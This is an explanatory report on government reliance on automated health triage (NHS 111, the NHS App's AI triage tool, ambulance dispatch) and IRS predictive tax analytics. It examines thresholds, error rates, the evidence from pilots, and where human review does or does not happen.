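# Government dependence on automated health triage and predictive tax analytics

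## What these systems do, and what it means to depend on them

Automated health triage and predictive tax analytics are two kinds of software that governments use to decide which cases an expert looks at first. Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need care and which service should give it. A triage system takes in symptoms, age and sometimes medical history, and assigns each person an outcome, called a disposition, such as an ambulance, a same-day appointment or advice on looking after themselves at home. Predictive tax analytics estimates which tax returns are likely to contain errors or fraud. Tax administrations use the estimates to select returns for audit and to decide which refunds to hold until someone has checked them.

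Automated health triage and predictive tax analytics both exist because expert time is scarce. A health service can't put a doctor on every call, and a tax administration can't audit every return. *Compliance management* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, reports that on average close to 30% of staff in the tax administrations it compares work on audit, verification and investigation. When they examine an honest return, they have less time for dishonest ones. Long before computers, nurses and tax inspectors used experience and a few rules of thumb to decide which cases needed attention, and software now does this faster and for far more cases.

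The ranking is of little use without people to act on it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax administration. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an IRS official warned that the agency might not deploy a model for prioritising audits because the programme might no longer have the staff to carry them out.

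These tools are now common, at least in tax administration. According to the OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025), the share of tax administrations using artificial intelligence (AI) rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, with another 24% in the process of introducing it. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) notes that uptake is strongest in detecting fraud and evasion.

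### Rules, trained models and language models

"AI" is a loose word for these systems, and using it encourages overgeneralization. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 prominent papers on AI in government and found that 41% drew more general conclusions than the system they had studied could support. It sorts systems into five classes, but for triage and tax it is mostly enough to separate fixed rules, trained models and language models.

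Experts write fixed rules and programmers turn them into code. A triage rule might send an ambulance to any adult with crushing chest pain and breathlessness. A tax rule might reject a claim for a child who already appears on someone else's return. An auditor can trace each decision to a line that somebody wrote, which is an advantage, but the line may still be wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months, which looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave. They also point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for any reader to keep in mind.

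Developers train a model on past cases with known outcomes, such as calls matched with the hospital's later diagnosis or tax returns matched with the audit's findings. A fitting procedure finds the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the software multiplies each fact about a case by its weight, adds the products to get z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An expert can read the weights and see which facts raise the probability. Even experts can't usefully follow the logic of a random forest (hundreds of decision trees whose results the software combines) or a neural network, so they have to test it by feeding it cases and checking the results. Agencies accept this because such models often perform better on complicated data. All of these models depend on which cases were examined in the past, so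 if auditors have spent ten years looking mainly at small restaurants, their model will reflect small restaurants better than other businesses.

The International Growth Centre's *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026) describes language models as systems that learn from vast amounts of text and predict the most likely sequence of words. In triage, a language model can question a patient in ordinary language or summarize the answers for a nurse. In tax, the main public use of language models so far is in virtual assistants that answer taxpayers' questions. The OECD's *AI in Government* notes that some of these assistants now incorporate language models.

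Language models bring two difficulties that a model built in-house for one task mostly avoids. First, an outside company has usually trained the model, so the agency can't inspect the training data and may be tempted to trust the company's general test results instead of testing the model on the agency's own cases. Second, when someone asks the model to explain an output, its fluent answer may not match how it produced that output. Rystrøm and colleagues cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An error in a triage summary, such as a missing symptom, would be harder to notice because the nurse reading it would have no particular reason to suspect one.

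A single system can combine these types. For example, a language model might take the patient's history while fixed rules assign the disposition. The possible failures of each part then need to be considered separately.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Four terms recur throughout the subject.

- A risk score is a number by which a model ranks cases by likely illness, error or fraud. Example: a return that scores 0.83 goes above one that scores 0.40 on the auditor's list.
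- A threshold is the score above which the agency flags a case or acts on it. Example: the agency holds every refund that scores above 0.9.
- A false positive is a case that the system flags wrongly. Example: an honest taxpayer waits for a refund because her return resembles a thief's.
- Drift is loss of accuracy as people, law or behaviour depart from the data behind the model. Example: parliament creates a new tax credit, and a model built on older returns treats ordinary claims for it as suspicious.

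People choose the threshold at which a system flags a case. FedScoop, a news site on US government technology, describes an IRS tool that assesses the output of several machine-learning models to flag possible fraud, which a person then reviews. With a tool of this kind, the agency sets the threshold based on how many reviewers it has and how willing it is to bother honest people. Data can't determine how willing it should be.

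Undertriage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and overtriage means rating it as more urgent. If a service lowers the threshold for sending an ambulance, it gets less undertriage but more overtriage, and at some point ambulances sent to less urgent cases are unavailable for the people who need them.

False positives are easy to misjudge because they can be measured as a share of the returns flagged or of all returns filed. The IRS uses filters to select returns that identity thieves may have filed. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds* reports that 52% of the returns these filters selected in processing year 2024 were legitimate, and that the 2.4 million legitimate returns selected in calendar year 2024 were 1.4% of all returns filed. Both figures can be true because, when fraud is rare, a filter that classifies nearly every return correctly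 can still be wrong about most of the returns it flags. For example, if 1% of a million returns were fraudulent, a filter that caught 90% of the fraudulent returns and wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate ones would flag 9,000 fraudulent returns and 9,900 legitimate ones.

### Advice and automatic decisions

How much an error matters depends on what happens next, especially on whether action follows without an official's involvement. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) counts six arrangements as automated decision-making. In the most limited, software summarises information and sets out options for an official to choose between. In others, it recommends a single outcome that the official can accept, alter or reject, or it "executes a decision outcome unless overridden by a human". Software may also pass the decision to a person, replace a decision a person has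 already made, or handle the whole process alone.

For someone worried about dependence, the main distinction is between software that recommends an outcome and software that carries it out unless an official overrides it. If officials are ill, overloaded or not paying attention, cases pile up when the software only recommends, but all of its decisions take effect when it acts by default.

GAO found that in most of the IRS's compliance and fraud work, a model gives a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to pursue the case. It also found two fraud-detection uses in which the model acts without prior human review. In one, the model decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had earlier flagged as at risk of identity theft. In the other, it pauses a refund when the return may involve identity theft, and an employee reviews the case afterwards.

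The IRS's identity theft filters selected about 7.5 million returns in 2024 and 2025, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2026), which audits the agency. The IRS generally holds a selected return and its refund until it can authenticate the return, so the hold is the default and staff work to lift it. Taxpayers who need to prove their identity can ring a dedicated line. Staff answered 19% of the 2.4 million calls to that line in the 2026 filing season, according to the IRS's *Highlights a largely successful filing season and priorities for 2027* (2026), which summarises a report by the National Taxpayer Advocate, the agency's internal ombudsman.

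Recommendations can also become automatic decisions without anyone changing the software. A nurse with a full queue and ninety seconds per call may accept nearly every recommendation on her screen, even though she is formally the one deciding. This is partly why Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards object to legal definitions that cover only "solely" automated decisions, such as the one in the European Union's data protection law. Under such a definition, token human involvement is enough to exclude a decision.

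### Use, reliance and critical dependence

A state can use a model without relying on it, and rely on it without being in serious trouble if it fails.

A tax inspector who knows the local building trade might pick her own cases, then check a model's risk scores to see whether she has missed anyone. She uses the model but does not depend on it, because she would pick nearly the same cases without it.

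Suppose a telephone triage line uses software that lets call handlers with no clinical training deal with most callers, while nurses take the difficult ones. The line relies on the software because managers set staffing levels assuming it would work. If it fails, the nurses take every call. Waits get longer and some callers give up, but urgent cases still get through in time.

A function is critically dependent on a model when nobody could keep it at its minimum acceptable level without the model for as long as a replacement would take. The same telephone line could become critically dependent in five years, with no change to the software, if the nurses left and managers didn't replace them because the line was running well. The call handlers can't judge urgency unaided, and hiring nurses or installing another system takes months.

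Tax administration shows some signs of moving in this direction, though they are hard to interpret. Between 2014 and 2023 the population per full-time tax employee rose by around 15% on average, which the OECD takes as a sign that digital tools have helped to maintain service levels. That is probably right, but the rise also means that fewer staff per taxpayer would be available if the tools stopped working. The figure doesn't distinguish predictive models from online filing and other plain automation, so it is weak evidence about models in particular.

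The same caution applies to the IRS, which issued about 90 million refunds in the 2026 season. Checking each one by hand for ten minutes would take about 15 million hours, or a full year's work for about 7,500 people, and most refunds are due within a few months. The IRS therefore can't screen them all by hand, but it may not be critically dependent on its trained models, since a cruder set of fixed rules might stop enough fraud to get through a season.

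### Where health and tax differ

A triage error can kill within hours. If the system rates a heart attack as suitable for a routine appointment, the patient may die before anyone reviews the call, and no appeal or compensation can undo that. The mistake often becomes visible, though, because the patient arrives at a hospital or dies, and an investigator can compare the system's recommendation with what happened next. Investigators can still miss errors when patients recover despite bad advice, or when they go to a service whose records nobody links to the call.

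A missed tax evader may leave no trace. About 60% of audits lead to an adjustment, a rate that the OECD describes as stable from 2018 to 2023. This rate covers only the returns that auditors examine, so a model that steers them towards small, easy errors could keep it at 60% while large frauds go undetected. Evaders, unlike most patients, also have a reason to learn what the model looks for and avoid it. A tax model could therefore get worse for years before anyone noticed, unless officials also audit some returns at random.

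The state can usually repay a taxpayer it wrongly pursued, but repayment does not undo the harm caused by the delay, such as an eviction. According to the IRS summary, the agency suspended more than 14 million individual returns during processing in the 2026 season, and over a million people got their refunds late, after waiting about five and a half weeks on average. Some people whose returns the filters froze needed the money for rent, groceries or medical bills. Victims of identity theft waited about 20 months for the agency to resolve their cases.

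Priorities differ between the two sectors because a health service has less time to correct an error, while a tax administration has more trouble detecting one. But in both, the state has let software help choose who gets an expert's time, and the people who lose out often never learn of that choice. Those responsible for either system therefore need to know how often the software is wrong and who would sort the cases if it stopped working.

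## Tracing what a health triage system decides

To judge how far a health service depends on its triage software, an overseer first has to know which decisions the software makes. The simplest method is to follow one patient from first contact to treatment and, at each point where the path could have gone another way, ask what would have happened if the software had given a different answer. If the patient would have ended up somewhere else, and nobody would have stepped in beforehand, the software determined the outcome, even if a member of staff clicked the button.

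### A call to NHS 111

England's National Health Service (NHS) runs 111, a free phone line for people who need medical help soon but don't think they need an ambulance. A call handler without clinical training answers and works through NHS Pathways, a large set of question trees written by clinicians. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as deterministic and largely linear. The same answers always produce the same disposition, or recommended next step, so the system follows fixed rules rather than a trained model.

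Suppose a man of 58 rings on a Sunday evening with an ache in his upper stomach. The handler first asks about immediate danger, such as whether he is struggling to breathe or bleeding heavily. If an answer is alarming, the software stops the questioning and calls for an ambulance. It has then decided the outcome within the first minute, and few people would object.

If nothing alarming comes up, the handler picks the tree that fits the main symptom. The man said "stomach", but an ache there can come from the heart. A well-written stomach tree will check for heart trouble too, though perhaps later and in different words. The handler, a human, chooses the tree, often based on the caller's first sentence.

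The questions then run from the most serious explanations to the least. The handler reads each one out and records an answer, but it can be hard to decide whether a reply such as "sort of tight, I suppose" means yes. The first recorded answer that the rules class as serious enough fixes the disposition. The handler can ask a clinician for help but can't simply choose a milder one. Because the call moves to less serious explanations only as answers rule out the worse ones, vague answers tend to leave people at a more urgent level. Shaw and colleagues note that such systems may overtriage as a precaution when information is limited.

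The disposition also determines whether a clinician gets involved. Some callers go through to a nurse, paramedic or doctor, who can ask their own questions and change the result. Others get closing advice from the handler and hang up, so the question tree's result is final for them.

Finally, a second program, the Directory of Services, lists nearby services that are open and accept patients with that disposition. If someone has entered the wrong closing time, the man can arrive to find the service closed even though the disposition was correct. The handler may book him a slot or pass his details electronically to the ambulance service. A cyberattack on a 111 supplier disrupted these transfers in 2022. When the disposition is an ambulance but the case is rated less urgent, a clinician will often ring back to check before one sets off.

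NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026), which includes revised data published in August 2026, gives the volumes for April 2025 to March 2026. The service received 19,883,700 calls and answered 18,573,800 of them, after 54 seconds on average. It issued 17,555,800 final dispositions:

| Disposition | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact or speak to primary care | 7,496,700 | 43% |
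| Ambulance | 2,089,700 | 12% |
| Self-care | 1,498,200 | 9% |
| Attend a major or specialist emergency department | 1,238,600 | 7% |
| Contact or speak to a dentist | 1,037,300 | 6% |
| Everything else | about 4,195,000 | 24% |

Clinicians or clinical advisers assessed 7,833,500 calls, or 45% of those triaged. The other 55%, between nine and ten million calls, ended without such an assessment. This is probably the most useful figure in the set for judging dependence, because it shows how many calls handlers settle with a question tree. An overseer should ask how the 55% divides between dispositions, because telling ten thousand people to stay at home without a clinician's involvement is much more worrying than sending ten thousand to a dentist.

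NHS England also reports that 81% of patients were very or fairly satisfied with how 111 handled the whole process. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since someone who goes to hospital needlessly may still be satisfied with the service.

Published shares are also easy to misread. In provisional figures from NHS England (2025) for September 2025, ambulance referrals were 12.2%, close to the share for the whole year, but recommendations to attend an "emergency treatment centre" were 14.0%, double the 7% in the table. The most likely reason is that the 14.0% includes urgent treatment centres, which treat injuries such as sprains and minor burns. Someone who compared the two numbers without checking could conclude that the software had become half as cautious.

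People can also skip the call handler by using 111 online. NHS England's *NHS Pathways monthly triage data* (2025) records 625,680 completed online journeys in September 2025. Patients read the questions on a screen and choose their own answers, so nobody hears that they are short of breath or confused. Unless the result is a call back from a clinician, only the patient can overrule it. Telephone triage is brief, with a median time of 326 seconds in the same month from the start of triage to the end of the handler's advice.

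### The triage tool in the NHS App

The NHS App already lets patients in England order repeat prescriptions and see their medical records. Full Fact's *Is the government on track to make the NHS App* (2026) quotes the pledge in the government's ten-year health plan that by 2028 the app will be "a full front door to the entire NHS". An AI triage tool, called My NHS GP in Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, is a large part of that plan.

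A patient opens the NHS App and describes a problem. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*, the tool then asks questions based on the patient's earlier answers and may request more information or a photo. It summarises the symptoms to help a clinician diagnose the problem and decide which patients to prioritise. After a clinician reviews the summary, the patient hears about the next steps by phone or text message.

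Public descriptions differ on who decides. HTN describes a clinician's review before the patient hears anything. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes a tool that either directs patients to the most appropriate service, such as a pharmacy or A&E (a hospital emergency department), or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise care. The first option appears to mean that some patients get an answer straight from the software. UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* reports that clinicians will review all the tool's advice during the trial and can override it. NHS England's *The NHS App from digital front door to lifelong companion* also promises clinical review. None of these statements sets a time limit for the review or commits the NHS to keeping it once the tool is available to everyone.

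The time limit matters because the software's rating is the only one in force until a clinician reviews the case. Suppose a woman describes a sudden, severe headache at 6.40 in the morning and the practice's clinicians start reading summaries at eight. If the tool recognises a possible bleed in the brain, it can tell her at once to ring 999, the emergency number. If it doesn't, her summary waits with the rest. If the tool also sets the order in which clinicians read the summaries, hers may be the fortieth they reach, several hours after she sent it.

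Some practices already use tools with much less human involvement. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* reports that more than 200 GP practices and primary care networks, covering around three million patients, use the commercial product Smart Triage. According to Management in Practice, an evaluation at one practice found that the tool allocated 91% of appointments without any staff or clinical intervention. Clinical review of every case therefore continues only if a health service chooses to fund it. Pulse reports that earlier in 2026 NHS England called the NHS App's tool necessary because the "money isn't there" to meet demand on general practice by other means. A health service under that pressure will be tempted to reduce clinical review once the tool has gone a year or two without a scandal.

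NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year of its July 2026 announcement, and HTN reports that these patients are in London. All app users are due to get it by April 2028. Patients will still be able to phone their practice, and many will want to. In a Health Foundation survey cited by Pulse, only 49% of respondents said they were willing to use the feature. For years to come, practices will therefore need staff who can triage by phone, which also gives some protection if the tool fails.

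### What the pilot measured

The evidence in the announcement came from Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients at four sites. NHS England said an initial trial there reduced the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%, while patient satisfaction held steady. About two days later, the health secretary said in an interview, reported in LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*, that the pilot had cut "the volume of calls for the 8am rush by about a third".

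Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI* (2026) reprints NHS England's reply to journalists about how it calculated the 29%. NHS England said it used the practice's phone records to compare the monthly average for December 2024 to April 2025, before the tool, with the average for the same months a year later. Using the same months removes the effect of winter, but not the effect of anything else that changed during the year, and there was no similar practice without the tool to compare against.

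Trust the Evidence, a newsletter on medical evidence, complained twice to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog. The newsletter's *The 29% AI miracle statistic* describes what followed. The data that NHS England released in September counted calls entering a queue, so one person who rang five times would count as five. Adjusted for working days, the fall was about 27.5%, not 29%. The practice also seems to have been using an AI system to manage calls before NHS England's baseline period. The regulator asked NHS England to clarify which intervention the figure is meant to measure, and to identify the evidence for the claims about the 8am rush and patient satisfaction. The complainants' account deserves some caution, but the difference between calls and people is enough on its own to make the original wording wrong.

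Patients across England were also moving online in those months. According to NHS England's *Record GP access figures* (2026), practices received 8.6 million online consultation requests in February 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, or 53.4% more after adjusting for the growing number of practices covered. Some callers at Wealden Ridge might therefore have switched to online forms even without the new tool. Pulse noted in July that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had just moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell.

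Fewer calls entered the phone queue, which is a real benefit to patients trying to get through at eight in the morning. But the number of calls doesn't show whether the tool told someone with a heart attack to see a pharmacist. To find that out, someone would have to take every request the tool rated non-urgent and check whether the patient rang 999, went to A&E or died in the following days.

The closest thing to a safety test is a preprint, *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage*, which Trust the Evidence's *The Miracle Statistic Revisited* (2026) identifies as a study of the Sussex pilot. The preprint compared Visiba Triage's decisions with those of GPs (family doctors) for 649 patients who asked for same-day appointments between January and June 2024. The two agreed on 83.7% of cases across eight levels of urgency.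 When the tool erred, it usually rated cases as too urgent, and the GPs reclassified none of its non-urgent cases as emergencies. Patients aged 60 and over were markedly less satisfied than younger ones.

These results are encouraging, but the study compared the tool with the GPs' opinions, not with what later happened to the patients. If the tool and the GP both classified a heart attack as indigestion, that would count as agreement. The sample is also small for this purpose, as the calculation at the end of this section shows.

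Visiba Triage is still being tested at Wealden Ridge. The University of Oxford is leading a project there, from March 2026 to August 2027, that adds information from medical records to the patient's own description. This addresses a weakness, since two people with the same symptoms may need very different care if one has a heart condition. The project will look at waiting times, continuity of care and value for money. The supplier's lead on the project has said that it may eventually be possible to automate some clinical pathways safely for certain groups of patients. The software could then answer some requests that a clinician reads today.

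### Ambulance dispatch and tuberculosis screening

Emergency calls follow a similar path to 111 calls, with less time at every step. Some ambulance services in England use NHS Pathways for 999 calls, and others use a rival set of scripted questions. The 25.4 million calls that NHS England counted through NHS Pathways in the year to September 2025 include both 111 and 999 calls. The call handler first establishes whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The software uses the answers to assign a category, which determines how long the patient can expect to wait. For the most urgent category, which includes cardiac arrests, the national standard is an average of seven minutes. For the next, which includes most suspected strokes, it is 18 minutes. In the third category, ambulances should reach nine in ten patients within two hours.

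A human dispatcher then chooses which vehicle to send, but works from a list already sorted by category. If a relative describes a stroke as a fall, and the handler records a fall, the patient can be placed in the two-hour group without anyone having decided that a stroke can wait. Clinicians in the control room can ring back and upgrade the call, but they have the least time to do this on busy nights, when the list is long and their help is most useful.

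In countries where tuberculosis is common and radiologists are scarce, health workers screen for it by taking a portable X-ray machine to a village or prison and X-raying the chest of everyone who turns up. A model scores each image for signs of the disease. People whose images score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, and the rest do not. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended such software as an alternative to a human reader for people aged 15 and over.

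The laboratory test will correct most false alarms, but a negative result is usually final for that visit. If the threshold is too high for the local population, people with early disease go home, where they may infect their families, and no doctor sees their images. As in tax, the threshold depends partly on capacity. A team that X-rays 300 people a day but can test only 30 will want a threshold that flags about one in ten. Scars from past tuberculosis can also raise the score, so the same threshold produces more false alarms where many people have had the disease.

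Similar software would decide much less in a hospital where a radiologist reads every image anyway. According to the University of Oxford's announcement, a £20 million government plan would put AI analysis of chest X-rays into every NHS trust in England by 2029. The plan will create dependence only if radiologists stop reading the images that the software marks as normal.

### Missed emergencies and needless ones

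Two measures describe how well a triage system picks out emergencies. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a tool with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity has one million users, 0.5% of whom need emergency care.

There are 5,000 emergencies and 995,000 other cases. The errors are:

- missed emergencies = 5,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 250
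- people sent to emergency care needlessly = 995,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 99,500

The tool sends 104,250 people to emergency care, of whom 4,750 need it, or about one in 22. It sends 895,750 people elsewhere, of whom 250 need emergency care, or roughly one in 3,600. A GP who read 100 of these low-rated summaries every working day would see a missed emergency about once in seven weeks. Staying alert for something that rare is hard, and better summaries will only partly fix this weakness of human review.

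The table below shows how both errors change as the threshold moves. It assumes that the scores of emergencies and of other cases follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the 95% and 90% above. A real tool's figures would differ, but the pattern would be much the same.

| Threshold for emergency care | Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed | People sent needlessly |
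| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 99% | 73% | 50 | 268,650 |
| Low | 98% | 81% | 100 | 189,050 |
| Starting point | 95% | 90% | 250 | 99,500 |
| High | 90% | 95% | 500 | 49,750 |
| Very high | 80% | 98% | 1,000 | 19,900 |

Each time the threshold is lowered, the number of needless visits for each additional emergency caught rises. Lowering it from high to the starting point catches 250 more emergencies and causes 49,750 more needless visits, about 200 for each additional emergency. Lowering it from low to very low catches only 50 more, with about 1,600 needless visits for each.

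Needless visits to A&E can lead to deaths by lengthening the wait for everyone else, so saving one life doesn't justify an unlimited number of them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing the NHS for the AI Era* cites an estimate by the Royal College of Emergency Medicine that about 300 deaths a week in 2024 were associated with long waits in A&E. The association doesn't prove that the waits caused all of those deaths, but they probably caused some.

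Scale also matters, because an error rate that looks harmless in a pilot might be unmanageable nationally. A hundred thousand extra visits would hardly register in a system with about 28 million A&E attendances a year, a figure the health secretary gave LBC. But practices in England received 83 million online consultation requests in the year to February 2026. If the tool handled all of them with the error rates of the starting point, and 0.5% were emergencies, it would miss about 21,000 emergencies and send 8.3 million people to emergency care needlessly, adding nearly 30% to current attendances. These are crude upper estimates, since many requests are for things like sick notes and some people would ignore the advice.

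The results also depend on who uses the tool. If 5% of the million users needed emergency care, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 2,500 missed emergencies and 95,000 needless referrals, and about one referral in three would be genuine. A government therefore can't assume that a supplier's figures from a hospital emergency department will hold for a phone app.

NHS Pathways has no numerical score, but it has the equivalent of a threshold. When its clinical authors reword a question about chest pain, or change which answer triggers an ambulance, the effect is like choosing a different threshold in this table. At 111's volumes, a change that gave one more in every hundred dispositions an ambulance outcome would add about 175,000 ambulance dispositions a year. Someone outside the team that writes the questions should see such a change before it goes live.

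The example also shows roughly how much evidence a tool like the one in the NHS App needs. If a study finds no missed emergencies among n patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Even if all 649 patients in the preprint had been rated non-urgent, that upper limit would be 0.46%. At the starting point, the example's tool misses 250 emergencies among 895,750 patients, or 0.03%. The study's results therefore couldn't distinguish a tool of that quality from one that missed emergencies sixteen times as often.

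One practice is too small to measure sensitivity much more precisely. If each of Wealden Ridge's 23,000 patients sent one request, about 115 would be emergencies, and a tool that caught 109 of them could have a true sensitivity between about 89% and 98%. With 200,000 patients in London, there would be about 1,000 emergencies, enough to estimate sensitivity to within 1.5 percentage points. Someone would have to link the requests to ambulance, hospital and death records, ideally well before April 2028. Shaw and colleagues expect to finish their evaluation by the end of January 2027 and plan to propose how the NHS should monitor such tools. But they are mainly using interviews, workshops and reviews of existing evidence, so someone else will have to count the missed emergencies.

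## Tracing what a tax model decides

An overseer can follow a tax return from filing to final result, just as they can follow a patient through triage. Tax returns are harder to trace because most taxpayers see only the refund and never learn which systems checked the return or how close it came to an audit.

### A return's path through the IRS

Suppose a woman in Ohio works part-time for a school and runs a small cleaning business. She files electronically in February and claims a refund of $2,400.

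The IRS first checks a return against fixed rules. It rejects the return if the taxpayer's name and Social Security number don't match, and it can correct an arithmetic mistake and change the refund without an audit. Even a small change to these rules can affect who is able to file electronically. Until 2025, the IRS rejected an electronic return if someone else had already claimed the same child, so a parent whose former partner filed first had to file on paper. The IRS now accepts the parent's electronic return if it includes an Identity Protection PIN, a number the IRS issues to verify a taxpayer's identity.

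Next, software screens the refund by comparing the return with the wages that the school reported in January, with her earlier returns and with patterns from known thefts. If the result suggests that a thief filed in her name, a model pauses the refund, and the IRS writes to ask her to prove who she is. Taxpayers who verify their identity online go through a private company, ID.me. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the IRS's identity checks with ID.me use machine learning to detect forged documents. A second model can therefore flag her driving licence as a forgery when she submits it to release the refund.

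Most refunds arrive within three weeks, but later in the year the IRS compares the return more fully with reports from banks, clients and payment companies, many of which arrive too late for refund screening. If a taxpayer's bank reported $900 of interest that she left out, the IRS sends her a letter proposing extra tax. An employee usually looks at the mismatch before the letter goes out, and the taxpayer can dispute the proposal. But if she has moved and never sees the letters, the proposed amount eventually becomes a debt without anyone having heard her side.

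Matching works well for wages and interest because somebody else reports them, but it can't detect $5,000 that her customers paid in cash. The IRS would have to audit her to find that. It has far too few auditors to examine every small business, so whether anyone looks at her return again depends largely on a score.

If the score is high, the return goes through classification, where the IRS decides which items to audit, if any, and what kind of employee should do the work. An examiner then reads the return, adds or drops items, and starts the audit. The audit can end with more tax, a refund or no change, and the taxpayer can appeal. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the examiner records each adjustment and its amount when closing the case. The IRS can therefore compare the items the software suggested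 with what the audit found.

### The discriminant score and the newer models

Since 1969 the IRS has scored individual returns with a formula called DIF, short for discriminant function. DIF accounted for about 29% of the audits that field examiners in the small business and self-employed division closed in fiscal year 2023, although the share varies widely from year to year. Other audits begin with leads such as a tip or a link to a return already under audit.

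The IRS keeps the formula secret, but the general method is standard. The score is a weighted sum of facts from the return, such as vehicle costs as a percentage of business income. To set the weights, analysts take returns that auditors have already examined, divide them into those with significant errors and those without, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. If the facts vary independently, the weight for each one is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the variance within the groups.

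Here is an example with invented numbers. Vehicle costs average 10% of business income on accurate returns and 25% on inaccurate ones, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their weight is the difference between the averages divided by the variance, 15/100, or 0.15. Charitable gifts average 3% of income on accurate returns and 4% on inaccurate ones, with a standard deviation of 4 points, so their weight is 1/16, or about 0.06. The cleaner reports vehicle costs of 35% and gifts of 2%. Her score is 35 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.06, or about 5.4. An average accurate return would score 1.7 and an average inaccurate one 4.0. Her return goes near the top of the list, almost entirely because of her vehicle costs.

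DIF is based on audits from the IRS's National Research Program, which examines a statistically representative sample of returns to measure how well taxpayers comply. The Treasury Department's *Agency Inventory of Use Cases* (2023) lists a redesign of this programme that uses machine learning to estimate compliance at lower cost and to help develop and validate the models that select returns.

If a model helps to choose the sample, analysts need to know each return's chance of selection. A return with a one-in-1,000 chance has to count for 1,000 returns, and one with a one-in-50 chance for only 50. Otherwise the results will lean towards the kinds of return the model selects most often. This weighting requires good records, but FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the IRS hadn't finished documenting several elements of its sampling models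 when GAO examined them.

TIGTA describes newer models that learn from current returns without using past audit results. For individual returns, the IRS trains a model on nearly all returns filed for the year, excluding those suspected of identity theft. The model computes an expected amount for each line the taxpayer filled in, and the lines furthest from the expected amount get the highest risk scores. If the expected amount for vehicle costs is $6,000 on the cleaner's $40,000 of business income and she reports $14,000, the $8,000 gap will probably put vehicle costs among the three items the IRS passes to the examiner.

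This model picks out items to examine on returns that DIF has selected, a job staff used to do by reading the returns. It doesn't choose whom to audit. IRS managers told TIGTA that different employees had reached different results on the same returns. They also said the change had freed 14 people to carry out audits, which they estimated could produce about $26 million a year in additional tax assessments.

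An unusual amount isn't necessarily wrong, since the cleaner may drive long distances between farmhouses. The model can also miss an error, which is harder to notice. If most small cleaning businesses overstate their vehicle costs by a third, the model will learn the inflated amount as normal and won't flag a business that overstates by that much. DIF can detect a common error like this because its weights come from audits. But those audits may be years old, while the newer model runs about six times for each tax year as returns come in, so a tax administration has good reason to keep both.

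### Recommendations and automatic actions

GAO counted 126 active AI projects at the IRS in June 2025. Of these, 43 were mainly for compliance and fraud detection, and 18 of the 43 were already in operation. Most only advise an official. The table lists the two exceptions, which act without prior human review, alongside some of the models that TIGTA examined.

| System | What the software does | What an official does |
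| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund pause | Stops a refund that may involve identity theft | Reviews the case afterwards and decides whether to release the money |
| Relief for flagged taxpayers | Decides whether to give relief to people whose accounts the IRS had flagged as at risk of identity theft | Does not review the decision beforehand |
| Individual return classification | Suggests three items to examine | Can drop them or add others |
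| Line Anomaly Recommender | Ranks returns of corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets | Judges the risk of highly ranked returns |
| Large Partnership Compliance | Ranks the largest partnerships by risk | Classifies a shortlist and decides which to audit |

The two automatic systems can fail in different ways. If the IRS wrongly pauses a refund, an employee should eventually review the case. If the relief model wrongly turns down a taxpayer, the flag stays on her account, and she may not know that a model was used to decide whether to remove it. If the model wrongly grants relief, it may help a thief. GAO describes a later staff review of pauses but not of relief decisions. An overseer should ask whether staff also review relief decisions, and how the IRS would find out about a wrong refusal.

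Officials mostly read returns near the top of a ranking, so the software's recommendation is usually final for a return near the bottom. TIGTA's figures for large partnerships show how many returns this can affect. The IRS identified 1,617 potential large partnerships for tax year 2021 and sent 150 of their returns to human classifiers. It did not send the classifiers the other 1,467, or 91%. By April 2024 the IRS had selected 82 partnerships for examination, including three from outside the 150.

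Those 82 partnerships averaged more than $10 billion in assets. A mistaken low ranking for one of them could cost more than thousands of errors on returns like the cleaner's. After GAO recommended better testing, the IRS began reviewing a sample of partnerships for which the model had flagged no risks. These reviews should catch some mistakes that ordinary audits would miss.

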